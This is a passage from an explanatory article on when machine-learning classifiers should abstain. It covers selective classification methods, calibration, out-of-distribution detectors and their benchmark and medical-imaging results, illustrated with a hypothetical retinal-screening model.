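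They also compared the highest probability with the score that Leibig and colleagues used, which measures how much a network's answers vary over repeated runs. The two scores did about equally well on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, the highest probability gave an error rate of 10% at 60% coverage, compared with more than 20% for the other score.

The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the held-out ones, and it holds only on average across the cases the model answers. If 5% of patients have a disease, a model could reach 95% coverage with no errors by answering for every healthy patient and declining every sick one. A maker who reports coverage should therefore report it separately for people with and without the disease.

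### Learning to abstain during training

A threshold leaves the network unchanged, but some methods train the network to learn which cases to decline. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) describes three well-known examples.

*SelectiveNet* adds two new outputs, or "heads", to the network's shared layers. A selection head gives each case a score *k* between 0 and 1, and the main prediction head learns mostly from the cases with high scores. With *c* as the target coverage and *L* as the prediction head's ordinary training loss for a case, the new loss is

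α × ( E[*L* × *k*] / E[*k*] + λ × max(0, *c* − E[*k*])² ) + (1 − α) × E[*L*_aux]

The fraction is a smooth version of selective risk. The squared term penalizes the network for answering less often than the target. Without it, the network could lower its loss by abstaining on almost every case. *L*_aux is the loss of the other new head, which makes the same predictions as the main one but learns from every case. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) explains that this keeps the shared layers from fitting only the easy cases. Developers drop the extra head after training. The constants α and λ set the balance between the parts.

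*Deep Gamblers* adds an extra class that stands for "abstain". If *s*_*y* is the probability the network gives to the true class and *s*_a the probability it gives to abstaining, the loss for a case is

−log(*s*_*y* + *s*_a / *o*)

The network can thus hedge by assigning some probability to abstention, though this reduces the loss less when *o* is higher. With *o* = 2, giving 0.3 to the true class and 0.6 to abstention earns the same loss as giving 0.6 to the true class and nothing to abstention. No training example is labeled "abstain", and *o* is the same for every case, so the loss doesn't directly identify the harder cases.

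*Self-adaptive training* also has an abstention class, but uses the network's own predictions to find the hard cases. The network first trains on the ordinary labels. After that, each example's target *t* becomes a running mixture of its label and the network's predictions for it. The loss is

−( Σ *t*_*i* log *s*_*i* + (1 − *t*_*y*) log *s*_a )

where *t*_*y* is the part of the target that still supports the original label. If the network keeps disagreeing with a label, *t*_*y* falls, and the growing weight 1 − *t*_*y* pushes the network towards abstaining on that example.

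*Self-Adaptive Training* (2020), the paper that proposed the method, gives these error rates on CIFAR-10:

| Coverage | Plain threshold | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Self-adaptive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | 6.79% | 6.12% | 6.05% |
| 95% | 4.55% | 4.16% | 3.49% | 3.37% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% | 2.19% | 1.93% |

Self-adaptive training has the fewest errors at every level, including 100%, where no method abstains, so part of its advantage comes from a more accurate classifier rather than better abstention. Its ranking also seems better. Declining a tenth of the pictures removed about 71% of its errors, compared with about 62% for the plain threshold. The figures for the other methods come from their own papers, so differences in training could account for some of its advantage.

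The advantage looks less secure in a broader test. Pugnana and colleagues compared 18 methods on 44 image and tabular datasets. They found no clear winner, and most methods did not differ by a statistically significant amount. In his doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) tested two methods that train networks to abstain, SelectiveNet and self-adaptive training. He ranked cases by the networks' highest class probability instead of their built-in abstention scores, because earlier work had found that this did better. A developer who already has a trained model can reasonably start with a threshold, which needs no retraining, and adopt a more complicated method only if it does better on the developer's own held-out cases.

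### The gap to a perfect ranking

In the worked example, the threshold left 3.75% of answers wrong where a perfect ranking would have left none. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, break this gap into five sources. If *a* is the model's accuracy when it answers everything, the best possible accuracy at coverage *c* is 1 when *c* is at most *a*, and *a*/*c* above that. The gap is the difference between this ideal and the accuracy the system achieves, and they bound it by a sum:

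gap(*c*) ≤ noise + approximation + ranking + sampling + optimization and shift

The *noise* term is the error that even the best possible classifier would make on the answered cases. If 30% of patients with indistinguishable photographs need referral, the best single answer for all of them is "no referral", and it is wrong for 30%. Rabanser and Papernot first tested the effect of noise on artificial data, using points in two interlocking crescents, one for each class. Accuracy fell across the curve as they scattered the points more widely and the crescents overlapped. They found the same with pictures whose labels people disagreed about. They then gave multiple-choice exam questions to Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google. Averaged over all coverages, the gap was 0.018 on the quarter of questions with the clearest answers and 0.316 on the quarter with the most disputed ones. No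 confidence score can remove this part of the gap, because the ideal ranking puts wrong answers last even when it is impossible to identify them from the input.

*Approximation* error arises when the model is too simple to learn the best rule. On the crescents, a straight-line classifier had a larger gap than a small neural network did. On the exam questions, the average gap fell from 0.107 to 0.082 when the researchers replaced the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model with a 12-billion-parameter one.

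The paper's formula for the approximation term does not quite match this description. It compares the probability that the model is right with the probability that the true class is 1. If a model assigns every case to class 1, these probabilities are equal and the term is zero, however bad the model is. The sum can then be smaller than the gap it is supposed to bound. Defining the term as the accuracy lost relative to the best possible classifier fixes the problem. The experiments measure the gap directly, so they do not depend on the formula.

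*Ranking* error is the accuracy lost by choosing the wrong cases to answer. It equals the average probability of being right among the fraction *c* of cases where that probability is highest, minus the average among the cases the system answers. Ranking error is zero if confidence orders cases by their probability of being right.

*Sampling* error comes from measuring performance on a finite number of cases, *n*. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving it takes four times as many cases. The remaining term covers distribution shift and training that stops short of the best weights. In the tests, the gap widened with heavier image corruption.

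These sources overlap, as Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge. A larger network often has both a smaller approximation error and a better ranking, so developers cannot always tell which improvement narrowed the gap.

### Why recalibration keeps the same ranking

Developers often try to improve confidence scores by recalibrating them, but this cannot change the risk-coverage curve if a higher score always maps to a higher score. The system still answers the same cases at each level of coverage. Suppose recalibration changes three patients' scores from 0.99, 0.90 and 0.80 to 0.92, 0.75 and 0.60. The new scores may be more accurate, but the patients' order is the same, so a system that can answer for only two of them chooses the same two as before.

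Recalibration still matters for Chow's rule, which compares a probability with the fixed threshold 1 − *d*. It changes how many cases pass the threshold, which moves the system to a different point on the same curve. Some forms of recalibration make the ranking worse. Histogram binning, for example, gives cases with similar scores the same value, so the system can no longer rank them against each other.

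The most widely used method, *temperature scaling*, divides all of a network's class scores by one constant before softmax turns them into probabilities. This never changes how cases rank by confidence when there are two classes, but occasionally can when there are three or more. Rabanser and Papernot give the example of two inputs with class scores (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3). Their highest probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512, but dividing the scores by 3 changes these to 0.411 and 0.428, which reverses the order. The first input loses more confidence because it has two moderately strong rival classes, while the second has one close rival and one distant one. Rabanser's results on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, show that such swaps are rare and make little difference. Each cell gives the average gap to a perfect ranking, followed by the average difference between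 stated confidence and actual accuracy. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Small network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain threshold | 0.086 / 0.142 | 0.033 / 0.052 | 0.031 / 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 / 0.008 | 0.033 / 0.045 | 0.032 / 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 / 0.116 | 0.028 / 0.034 | 0.028 / 0.046 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.065 / 0.019 | 0.026 / 0.026 | 0.026 / 0.030 |

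For the small network, temperature scaling removed almost all of the calibration error but hardly changed the gap. The *ensemble*, which averages the predictions of five separately trained networks, reduced the gap by about a quarter. It can reorder cases because the networks' predictions differ more for some cases than for others, and a single network's probabilities don't contain that information. It requires training and running five networks instead of one.

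A further experiment suggests that a single network could also rank its answers better. Rabanser and Papernot trained a small second network to predict the first one's errors from its internal features. On CIFAR-10, this added little to the first network's own confidence score. On CIFAR-100, the second network clearly outperformed both the plain and the temperature-scaled scores, so the internal features held information about errors that the confidence score did not contain. It had almost no advantage over the ensemble.

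### Selective calibration

Abstaining on likely errors is the wrong aim if the user needs a probability rather than a yes or no. Fisch and colleagues describe a patient with a 30% chance of developing lung cancer. The answer "no cancer" is probably right, but a doctor who knows the risk is 30% might plan care very differently. A model that answers only when it is likely to be correct tends to answer for patients with very high or very low risk, for whom a doctor may need it least.

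Fisch and colleagues propose *selective calibration*, in which the model answers when its stated probability is trustworthy, even if that probability is close to 0.5. If *f* is the stated probability, *Y* is 1 for patients who develop the disease, and *g* is 1 for patients the system answers, the condition is

E[*Y* | *f* = *q*, *g* = 1] = *q*, for every probability *q* that the system states

For example, of the patients for whom the model answers with a risk of 30%, 30% should develop the disease. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) draws the same contrast between an ordinary selector, which accepts cases the model is likely to get right, and this one, which accepts cases where confidence should match accuracy.

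An example simplified from Fisch and colleagues shows why confidence alone is not enough to decide which cases a model should answer. Suppose 80% of scans come from scanner A, where the model's probabilities are correct, and 20% come from scanner B, where the true risk is ten percentage points higher than stated. A selector that accepts only scans from A makes the answered cases perfectly calibrated. A confidence threshold cannot separate the scanners, because both produce high and low probabilities. Order-preserving recalibration cannot correct the error either, because it adjusts a stated 30% by the same amount for both scanners.

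A developer may not know which feature separates reliable probabilities from unreliable ones. Fisch and colleagues therefore leave the original model unchanged and train a small network to select which cases to accept. The network's inputs include the model's probabilities and several measures of how unusual the case is, such as its distance from the nearest training examples. The training loss penalizes the network for accepting cases whose predicted probabilities are far from their outcomes. They train the network on altered copies of the data, such as pictures with changed contrast, to prepare it for unfamiliar conditions.

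For lung cancer, they simulated a change of hospital by giving different weights to the 33 hospitals in a large US screening trial. They then tested the selector on 1,337 scans from Massachusetts General Hospital, whose patients and scans differed from those in the trial. Across their image and lung cancer tasks, the method typically reduced calibration error by 18% to 25% compared with standard approaches such as a confidence threshold. The lung cancer results varied more because there were fewer scans. The selector is not guaranteed to work under changes unlike those in the altered copies. Good calibration also doesn't make a model useful, since a model that gives every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

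### When confidence stops ranking cases correctly

A confidence threshold works only if confidence ranks new cases as it ranked the held-out ones. This condition failed badly for Hein and colleagues' picture classifier, whose confidence cut-off let through most of the house numbers. Suppose the eye model uses Chow's rule with *d* = 0.1, so it answers only when *p* is at most 0.1 or at least 0.9.

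For the adult with borderline retinopathy, *p* is close to 0.5, so the model abstains. The company has many photographs of similar eyes in its held-out set, so it can check that the model's confidence is low where errors are common.

If the blurred photo still shows faint signs of disease, *p* may be in the middle range, in which case the model abstains. But if the blur hides the small spots of bleeding that mark retinopathy, the eye may look healthy, and the model may output "no referral" with *p* = 0.03. The company has no data on which result is more common.

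The other camera can disrupt the ranking of cases by confidence even if it only lowers every score. Suppose a patient who needs referral would get *p* = 0.3 with the usual camera, so confidence is 0.7 and the model abstains. If the other camera lowers *p* to 0.08, confidence rises to 0.92 and the model answers "no referral", missing the disease. Something similar may have happened with the Philips mammograms in Switzerland.

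Nobody knows whether the premise holds for the 15-year-old. The model may rank teenagers' photographs as well as it ranks adults', but the company has no labelled photographs of teenagers to check this with.

Even a perfect ranking would miss the adult with the rare eye disease. If the patient has no retinopathy, the model can correctly answer "no referral for retinopathy" with a confidence of 0.98, and selective risk counts that answer as a success, but the patient still goes home with an undetected disease. To catch this case, a system has to measure how unusual the photograph is, regardless of the model's confidence.

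## Detecting that a case is unfamiliar

To catch cases like the rare eye disease, a system can compute an *unfamiliarity score*, which measures how much a photograph differs from the reference data. If the score is too high, the system abstains or flags the case. *Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection* means using such a score to decide whether an input comes from a different source than the reference data.

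Researchers test a detector on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Some report the AUROC, which measures how well the detector ranks unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones. Others set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then report the *false acceptance rate*, the share of unfamiliar inputs it also accepts.

### Scores from the model's outputs

The simplest method reuses the highest class probability and treats low values as unfamiliar. If the network's class scores are *s*_1 to *s*_*K*, it is

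highest probability = max over *i* of e^(*s*_*i*) / Σ_*j* e^(*s*_*j*)

The *energy score* uses only the total in the denominator, and low values again count as unfamiliar:

energy score = log Σ_*j* e^(*s*_*j*)

Suppose the eye model gives one photograph class scores of 8 and 2, and another 3 and −3. The leading score is ahead by 6 in both cases, so the highest probability is 0.998 for each, but their energy scores are 8.0 and 3.0. If most training photographs have energy scores near 8, the second photograph stands out even though the model is equally confident about it. However, ordinary training does not guarantee that unfamiliar photographs get low energy scores.

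### Scores from the model's internal features

Before a network computes its class scores, it reduces the photograph to a list of numbers called *features*. Distance scores measure how far a new case's features, *z*, are from those of the training cases.

The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far *z* is from the average of a class, in units that allow for how the features vary together. Developers calculate the average μ_*c* for each class *c* and one covariance matrix Σ, which records the spread of each feature and the correlations between them. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

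*D*² = min over *c* of (*z* − μ_*c*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ_*c*)

Suppose the eye model has two features. Photographs in the "no referral" class centre on (0, 0) and those in the "refer" class on (4, 0). Within each class, both features have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so they tend to rise and fall together. For a case that differs from a class centre by (*a*, *b*), the formula becomes

squared distance = (*a*² + *b*² − 1.6*ab*) / 0.36

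| Patient | Features | Squared distance from "no referral" | Squared distance from "refer" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 1.1 | 41.1 | 1.1 |
| B | (1, −1) | 10.0 | 14.4 | 10.0 |

Both patients are a straight-line distance of 1.41 from the "no referral" centre, and neither has an unusual value on either feature. Patient B is unusual because one feature is high while the other is low. If the features follow a normal distribution and distance is adjusted for their correlation, 57% of "no referral" cases lie farther from the centre than patient A, but only 0.7% lie farther than patient B.

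The *nearest-neighbour* score is the distance from *z* to the *k*-th closest training case. Computing it requires storing the training features but not assuming anything about their shape. If a class's features formed a ring, a case at the empty centre would have a Mahalanobis distance of zero, but its nearest-neighbour score would be high because no training case was close.

### Separate models of the inputs

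Developers can also train a second model on the inputs without their labels. A *density model* estimates *p*(*x*), how likely the training source is to produce an input like *x*, and inputs with low values count as unfamiliar. A *reconstruction model* learns to restore training images after compression or added noise. Developers hope it will restore unfamiliar images badly.

Density models sometimes rate unfamiliar inputs as more likely than familiar ones. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) explain that the region of highest density is often not where the data are. For example, if each of an image's 10,000 pixels is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the density is highest for a uniform grey image in which every pixel is 0. But the squares of the pixel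 values average 1, so almost every image lies about 100 units (√10,000) from the grey one, in a thin shell called the *typical set*. The distribution would practically never produce the grey image, even though its density is e^5000 times that of a typical image.

Even an accurate density model is not enough to determine how likely a case is to be an outsider. By Bayes' rule, the odds that *x* is an outsider depend on the ratio *p*(*x* | outsider) / *p*(*x* | familiar), and a density model supplies only the denominator. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which familiar data come from a normal distribution centred on 0 and outsiders from one centred on 2, both with a variance of 1. A density model correctly centred on 0 detects the outsiders with an AUROC of 0.86. Moving the model's centre far below 0 makes it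 fit the familiar data badly but raises AUROC to 0.92, because the score now ranks larger values as stranger. If the outsiders had been centred on −2, the same move would have lowered AUROC to 0.08. The best detector therefore depends on the distribution of the outsiders, which cannot be learned from the familiar data.

Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real features. When they gradually replaced the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis score with one that treats all features as uncorrelated and equally spread, the fit to ImageNet features worsened but the detection of outsiders improved. Reconstruction can also fail, because a model may restore unfamiliar images well. An image generator trained on ImageNet often accurately restored noisy pictures from a texture collection it had never seen, so its reconstruction loss detected them very poorly.

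One remedy is to measure whether an input is typical instead of whether its density is high. A check on distance from the centre would reject the grey image, whose distance is 0 instead of about 100. But Li and colleagues point out that a check on the average pixel value would accept it, because its average is the expected 0. Someone therefore still has to choose which property to check.

### Training on sample outliers

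In *outlier exposure*, developers show the network examples of outsiders during training and teach it to be uncertain about them. The loss is

E_familiar[ ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) ] + α × E_outlier[ ℓ(*f*(*x*′), *u*) ]

Here ℓ is the ordinary training loss, *f* the network's prediction, and *u* a target that gives every class the same probability. The constant α sets the weight of the outliers. With only two outcomes, as in the eye model, the target for an outlier is 0.5. The model would then give similar outputs for unfamiliar and borderline cases, so a clinic could abstain on both but could not tell them apart.

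Developers rarely have outliers that represent the ones a system will meet. *AP-OOD* (2026) says they usually substitute a large and varied collection of other data. Li and colleagues tested training with such a collection, called outlier exposure, on CIFAR-10. It improved detection for most outside collections, but not for handwritten digits. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered pictures of CIFAR-10's ten classes. The eye-screening company could similarly get less accurate readings of photographs from another camera.

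A related method adds an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but it failed to put hamsters and mice there, which are more like porcupines.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much a detector gains from training on the same outside collection it will be tested on. They left the networks unchanged and fitted a linear rule to the networks' features. For ImageNet networks, AUROC averaged 0.989 when the rule had trained on other pictures from the test collection, and 0.917 when it had trained only on different collections. For CIFAR-100 networks, it fell from 0.945 to 0.747. A distance score that used no outliers reached 0.808 on CIFAR-100, so training on different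 collections did harm there. Much of what the rule had learned was how to recognize particular collections.

### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

The difficulty of choosing outliers would matter less if an ordinary classifier's outputs and features already revealed them. Li and colleagues argue that they cannot be relied on to do so:

1. A classifier learns only what separates its own classes.
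2. Outsiders can share the features that it learns.
3. When outsiders do differ, the features that reveal them vary from one kind of outsider to another, so developers cannot select the right ones in advance.
4. Uncertainty about which label is right is not evidence about where the input came from.

Their simplest experiment shows how a distance score fails when unfamiliar cases share features with familiar ones. They trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then gave it photographs of dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. Training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog, since any feature that separates animals from vehicles was enough to identify cats.

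To see whether this also happens in larger networks, the team built an "oracle" for each of four networks trained on ImageNet. Each oracle was a linear classifier trained on the network's features for both familiar pictures and outsiders, labelled as such. No real detector has these labels, yet even the oracles could not cleanly separate the hardest outsiders from familiar pictures. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those features. That claim is too strong, because a non-linear rule might separate cases that a linear one cannot. On the other hand, Lee and Kang's results suggest that an oracle succeeds partly by recognizing the particular collection of outsiders it was trained on, which would not help against new ones.

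The team then tested whether detectors could make better use of the information in the features. They used the outside cases to pick out the most revealing combinations of features, which raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But in one network, the combinations that best revealed one outside collection made two others harder to detect.

Later studies found both problems elsewhere. *MOOD* (2026) examined networks that predict the properties of materials. In three of five tasks, even a classifier given labelled outsiders had an AUROC of about 0.5, so it found nothing in the features that distinguished them. In the other two, it reached 0.60, about 0.08 above the average detector. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) measured how networks' internal features changed when parts of the network were switched off. Across 19 settings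 with images, documents and text, a classifier given labelled outsiders detected them with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such labels matched it.

Scores computed from a model's outputs can misjudge whether a case is unfamiliar. Many ImageNet pictures show several objects, so more than one label is right and the network is uncertain even though the pictures are familiar. When Li and colleagues tested how well such scores separated only these pictures from unfamiliar ones, AUROC was about 0.6. Networks can also be confident about unfamiliar cases. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with nearly the same confidence as it had for real trucks. Across 14 networks and three outside collections, a score based on the highest class probability accepted an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar cases as familiar.

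Another problem with measures based on disagreement between several versions of a network, like the one Leibig and colleagues used on retinal photographs, is that disagreement shrinks as training data increase. More data leave less doubt about the right weights, but they do not make cases from outside the training population any more familiar. In Li and colleagues' test with airplanes, dogs and trucks, detection of unfamiliar cases got worse as the number of training examples grew.

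### Combined scores and broader features

Combining output scores and distance scores should help if they fail on different cases. When Li and colleagues added the two, detection of textures improved for some networks, but on two other collections the sum had no clear advantage over the better single score. Both scores can fail on the same case because a network computes its class scores from its features. If a dog and a cat have the same features, they also get the same class scores.

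A more promising reply is to change what the network learns. The first premise is true of a classifier trained only to separate its own classes, but many current systems start from a network trained on a large, varied dataset. Barkley and colleagues used features from DINOv3, a network trained on images without labels, without training it further. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, they reached an AUROC of 0.943, close to earlier results that needed labels and retraining. They also compared the Mahalanobis distance with a more complicated measure of typicality. Each did better on some datasets with weaker networks, but the difference was negligible with the strongest image and language networks, so the quality of the features mattered more than the choice of score.

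Li and colleagues had also tested large networks. Even with the largest, an earlier DINO model, their oracle had more than 5% error on the hardest outsiders, and real detectors did worse. They warn that a broad training collection may already include the supposed outsiders. In their tests, detection improved sharply for networks whose earlier training data covered the outside classes, although accuracy on the familiar classes hardly changed. A network that has already seen many eye diseases might well produce features that reveal a rare one. Results on everyday pictures do not show whether a general-purpose network would do the same.

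Better accuracy on familiar cases cannot replace broader features for detecting unfamiliar ones. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 networks that had the same design and training pictures but different training methods. Detection improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the standard network, and then declined slightly. No detector was best across all the networks.

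### Detecting origin or detecting error

Another reply accepts that origin is hard to detect and denies that it is the right target. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define a model's *scope* as the set of inputs on which its answer is correct:

scope of *f* = { *x* : *f*(*x*) = true answer for *x* }

They argue that a monitor should reject any input outside this set, wherever it comes from. An input's origin is also poorly defined. When they brightened CIFAR-10 pictures in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, with no obvious step at which the pictures became out-of-distribution.

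The team then simulated a perfect origin detector by using each picture's true origin. They tested two network designs on 27 outside collections: pictures of new classes, distorted pictures, and pictures altered to fool the network. In the median test with new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar pictures. It missed more errors with distorted and deliberately altered pictures, and it rejected many of these pictures even though the network had classified them correctly. The ranking of six real detectors also changed when the team scored them on detecting errors instead of origin.

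One recommended way to improve a monitor is to define what is familiar using only the training cases that the network gets right. In one detector, this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77% and hardly changed the share of rejections that were justified.

When developers can measure a model's errors, detecting those errors is a better target than detecting unfamiliar cases. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adopts this target for systems that help aircraft land. But the eye-screening company cannot measure its model's errors on teenagers. An error detector should also let through the patient with the rare disease whenever "no referral for retinopathy" is correct.

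*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a third check, on whether the network's internal features include those its answer normally relies on. If they are missing, the system discards the prediction, even if the image looks ordinary and the output has high confidence.

Developers are short of test cases whichever target they choose for a detector. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) notes that developers can measure how often a detector rejects suitable cases and compare detectors on particular datasets. But they cannot measure the overall share of unsuitable cases a detector catches, because they have no representative sample of all the cases it might receive.

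### The best acceptance rule

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, derive the best possible rule for rejecting errors from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result about choosing between two hypotheses. Let *p*_c(*x*) be the density of inputs that the model gets right and *p*_w(*x*) the density of those it gets wrong. The system should answer when

*p*_c(*x*) / *p*_w(*x*) ≥ threshold

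Among all rules that reject the same share of correct answers, this one accepts the fewest wrong answers.

Suppose the eye model reads 1,000 photographs and gets 900 right. One kind of photograph makes up 2% of the right answers (18) and 20% of the wrong ones (20), so its ratio is 0.1, and the model is right about this kind only 47% of the time. Ranking by the ratio always gives the same order as ranking by the probability of being right. The highest class probability is therefore the best score if it is calibrated, and Chow's rule also requires calibration.

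A distance score can approximate the ratio if it compares the distances to two groups of training cases. Let *u* be the distance from the new case to its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the training cases that the model got right, and *v* the same distance among those it got wrong. The new score is

log *v* − log *u*

High values mean that the case is closer to the model's successes than to its failures. Heng and Soh tested the score with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, on ImageNet and six variants that include sketches and distorted pictures. They averaged selective risk over all levels of coverage:

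| Score | Average selective risk |
|---|---|
| Ordinary nearest-neighbour distance | 9.8% |
| Highest class probability | 8.4% |
| New nearest-neighbour score | 5.9% |
| Gap between the two highest class scores | 5.7% |
| New nearest-neighbour score plus the gap | 5.0% |

The combined score did best in Heng and Soh's tests, although simple combinations had helped little in Li and colleagues' tests. Heng and Soh tried to detect errors, mostly on altered pictures of familiar classes, while Li and colleagues tried to detect unfamiliar cases. On product reviews, the best combination scored 13.6%, barely better than the 13.9% for the highest class probability (lower is better).

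The lemma covers new kinds of case, since both densities can include them, but the score estimates the densities from training cases alone. When a case is very far from every training case, *u* and *v* are almost equal and the score is close to 0. Moving the case ten times farther away hardly changes the score. Whether the system abstains then depends on whether its threshold is above or below 0, not on evidence about such cases.

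### Benchmark results in 2026

Detectors now do very well on some outsiders and badly on others. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested 21 of them on several outside collections, using a classifier trained on ImageNet. These are the false acceptance rates of the best detector for each:

| Outside collection | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% |
| NINCO (checked by hand for familiar classes) | 16.9% |
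| Textures | 21.2% |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

The team compiled the last collection itself, from 655 pictures that had been in ImageNet's validation data under a wrong label and belong to none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. The best of eight classifiers accepted 64.4% of the pictures. The false acceptance rate should be lower for ordinary pictures from outside those classes, because the 655 had already misled human checkers.

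Models that match images to text did better when the team gave them names for possible outsiders. The score is the share of a picture's similarity that goes to the familiar names:

familiar similarity / (familiar similarity + outside similarity)

Across eight such models, the average false acceptance rate was 77.8% with the best score that used only familiar names. It fell to 58.6% when a language model supplied the names of about 20 close relatives of each familiar class, and to 13.8% with the correct names of the outsiders. The lowest rate without the correct names was 51%. The models' features could therefore separate most of these pictures, but only when the models were given the correct names. Naming the outsiders may be easier in medicine than for everyday pictures because textbooks list rare eye diseases, though a model would also have to associate each name with the right appearance.

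Benchmark scores can also mislead because of how researchers build the test. Balachandran traced a detector's AUROC of 0.326, worse than guessing, to a class of office memos used as unfamiliar cases even though the network had trained on them. After he removed the memos from training, the same detector scored 0.911.

Results on one kind of image may not carry over to another. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) compared six methods on photographs of diseased plants and found that further training based on the energy score did best.

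### What each method would do with the five test cases

The five photographs are hypothetical, so the entries below are expectations based on how the methods work.

| Case | Output scores | Feature distance | Density or reconstruction | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred photo | Sometimes detect it | Probably detects it | Uncertain | Detects it if the outliers include blurred photos |
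| 15-year-old | Probably miss it | Probably misses it | Probably misses it | Probably misses it |
| Another camera | Sometimes detect it | Sometimes detects it | Probably detects it | Detects it if the outliers include similar cameras |
| Rare eye disease | Sometimes detect it | Depends on the features | Probably misses small signs | Detects it if the outliers include similar diseases |
| Borderline retinopathy | Detect it as ambiguous | Accepts it | Accepts it | Output stays near 0.5 |

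A model's confidence may fall too little when a photograph loses detail. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash questions about videos, then cut the number of frames from 18 to 6. The model's median stated confidence stayed at 0.9. Some answers did lose confidence, so with a fixed threshold, coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7% while the error rate stayed at about 9%. Density models could do worse with blur, because a smooth image, like the grey one, can have a high density. Blur is well suited to outlier exposure, since the company can easily make realistic outliers by blurring its own photographs.

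None of the scores is likely to identify the 15-year-old as unfamiliar more reliably than checking the date of birth. Training did not require the model to learn features that separate teenagers from adults, and a sharp photograph of a teenager's retina may look ordinary in every other way. If the company had enough photographs of teenagers to use as outliers, it would do better to label them and measure the model's accuracy on them.

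A different camera may change colour and fine texture throughout the image, and a density model is likely to detect this. The detector might then reject every photograph from a clinic that uses it, including those that the eye model reads correctly. Outlier exposure could make this worse by teaching the model to be uncertain about images from that camera.

The patient with the rare disease presents the same problem as the dogs. If the disease causes bleeding like that of retinopathy, its features may match those of the "refer" class, and the model refers the patient to a specialist for the wrong reason. If the model has no feature that responds to the disease, the classifier labels the eye healthy and the distance score does not flag it as unfamiliar.

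The system needs an output score to flag the adult with borderline retinopathy, because with a distance score it would probably accept a photograph that resembles many in the training data.

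## How well detection works on medical data

A detector can reject a CT scan sent to a chest X-ray model almost every time, but it may do no better than guessing when the unfamiliar cases are intensive-care patients younger than those in the training data. Most results on medical data fall between these extremes. In several tests, the best detectors of unfamiliar cases were poor at identifying the model's wrong answers.

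### Wrong and corrupted inputs

Researchers at the FDA and Johns Hopkins University built a detector from a network trained to separate healthy from abnormal chest X-rays (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*). They compared each new image's features with the average for the training images, and flagged the image if its similarity was more than three standard deviations above or below the mean. The detector flagged 98.4% of images that were not chest X-rays, such as CT scans and bone X-rays, and only 0.9% of chest X-rays.

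Images of the right body part from the wrong view were harder to detect. For a model that expects horizontal CT slices, their detector flagged 98.5% of slices in other orientations but also 11.6% of the correct ones, even though it had trained on labelled examples of both. With features from a reconstruction model, which learns without labels, the detector caught only 1.4% of the wrongly oriented slices. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) found a similar difference with a density model, whose AUROC was 1.00 for image collections very unlike the training data and averaged 0.90 for more similar ones.

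Patient records can also contain impossible values. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) tested 24 detectors on two databases of intensive-care patients, eICU and MIMIC-IV. One test multiplied a single measurement by 10 or by 1,000, as a misplaced decimal point might. On eICU, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.84 for the smaller error and 0.92 for the larger. The highest class probability from the simplest of the three networks tested had AUROCs of 0.41 and 0.14, both worse than guessing, because the network was more confident about the corrupted records than about the real ones. The larger error made this worse, as Hein and colleagues' theorem would suggest.

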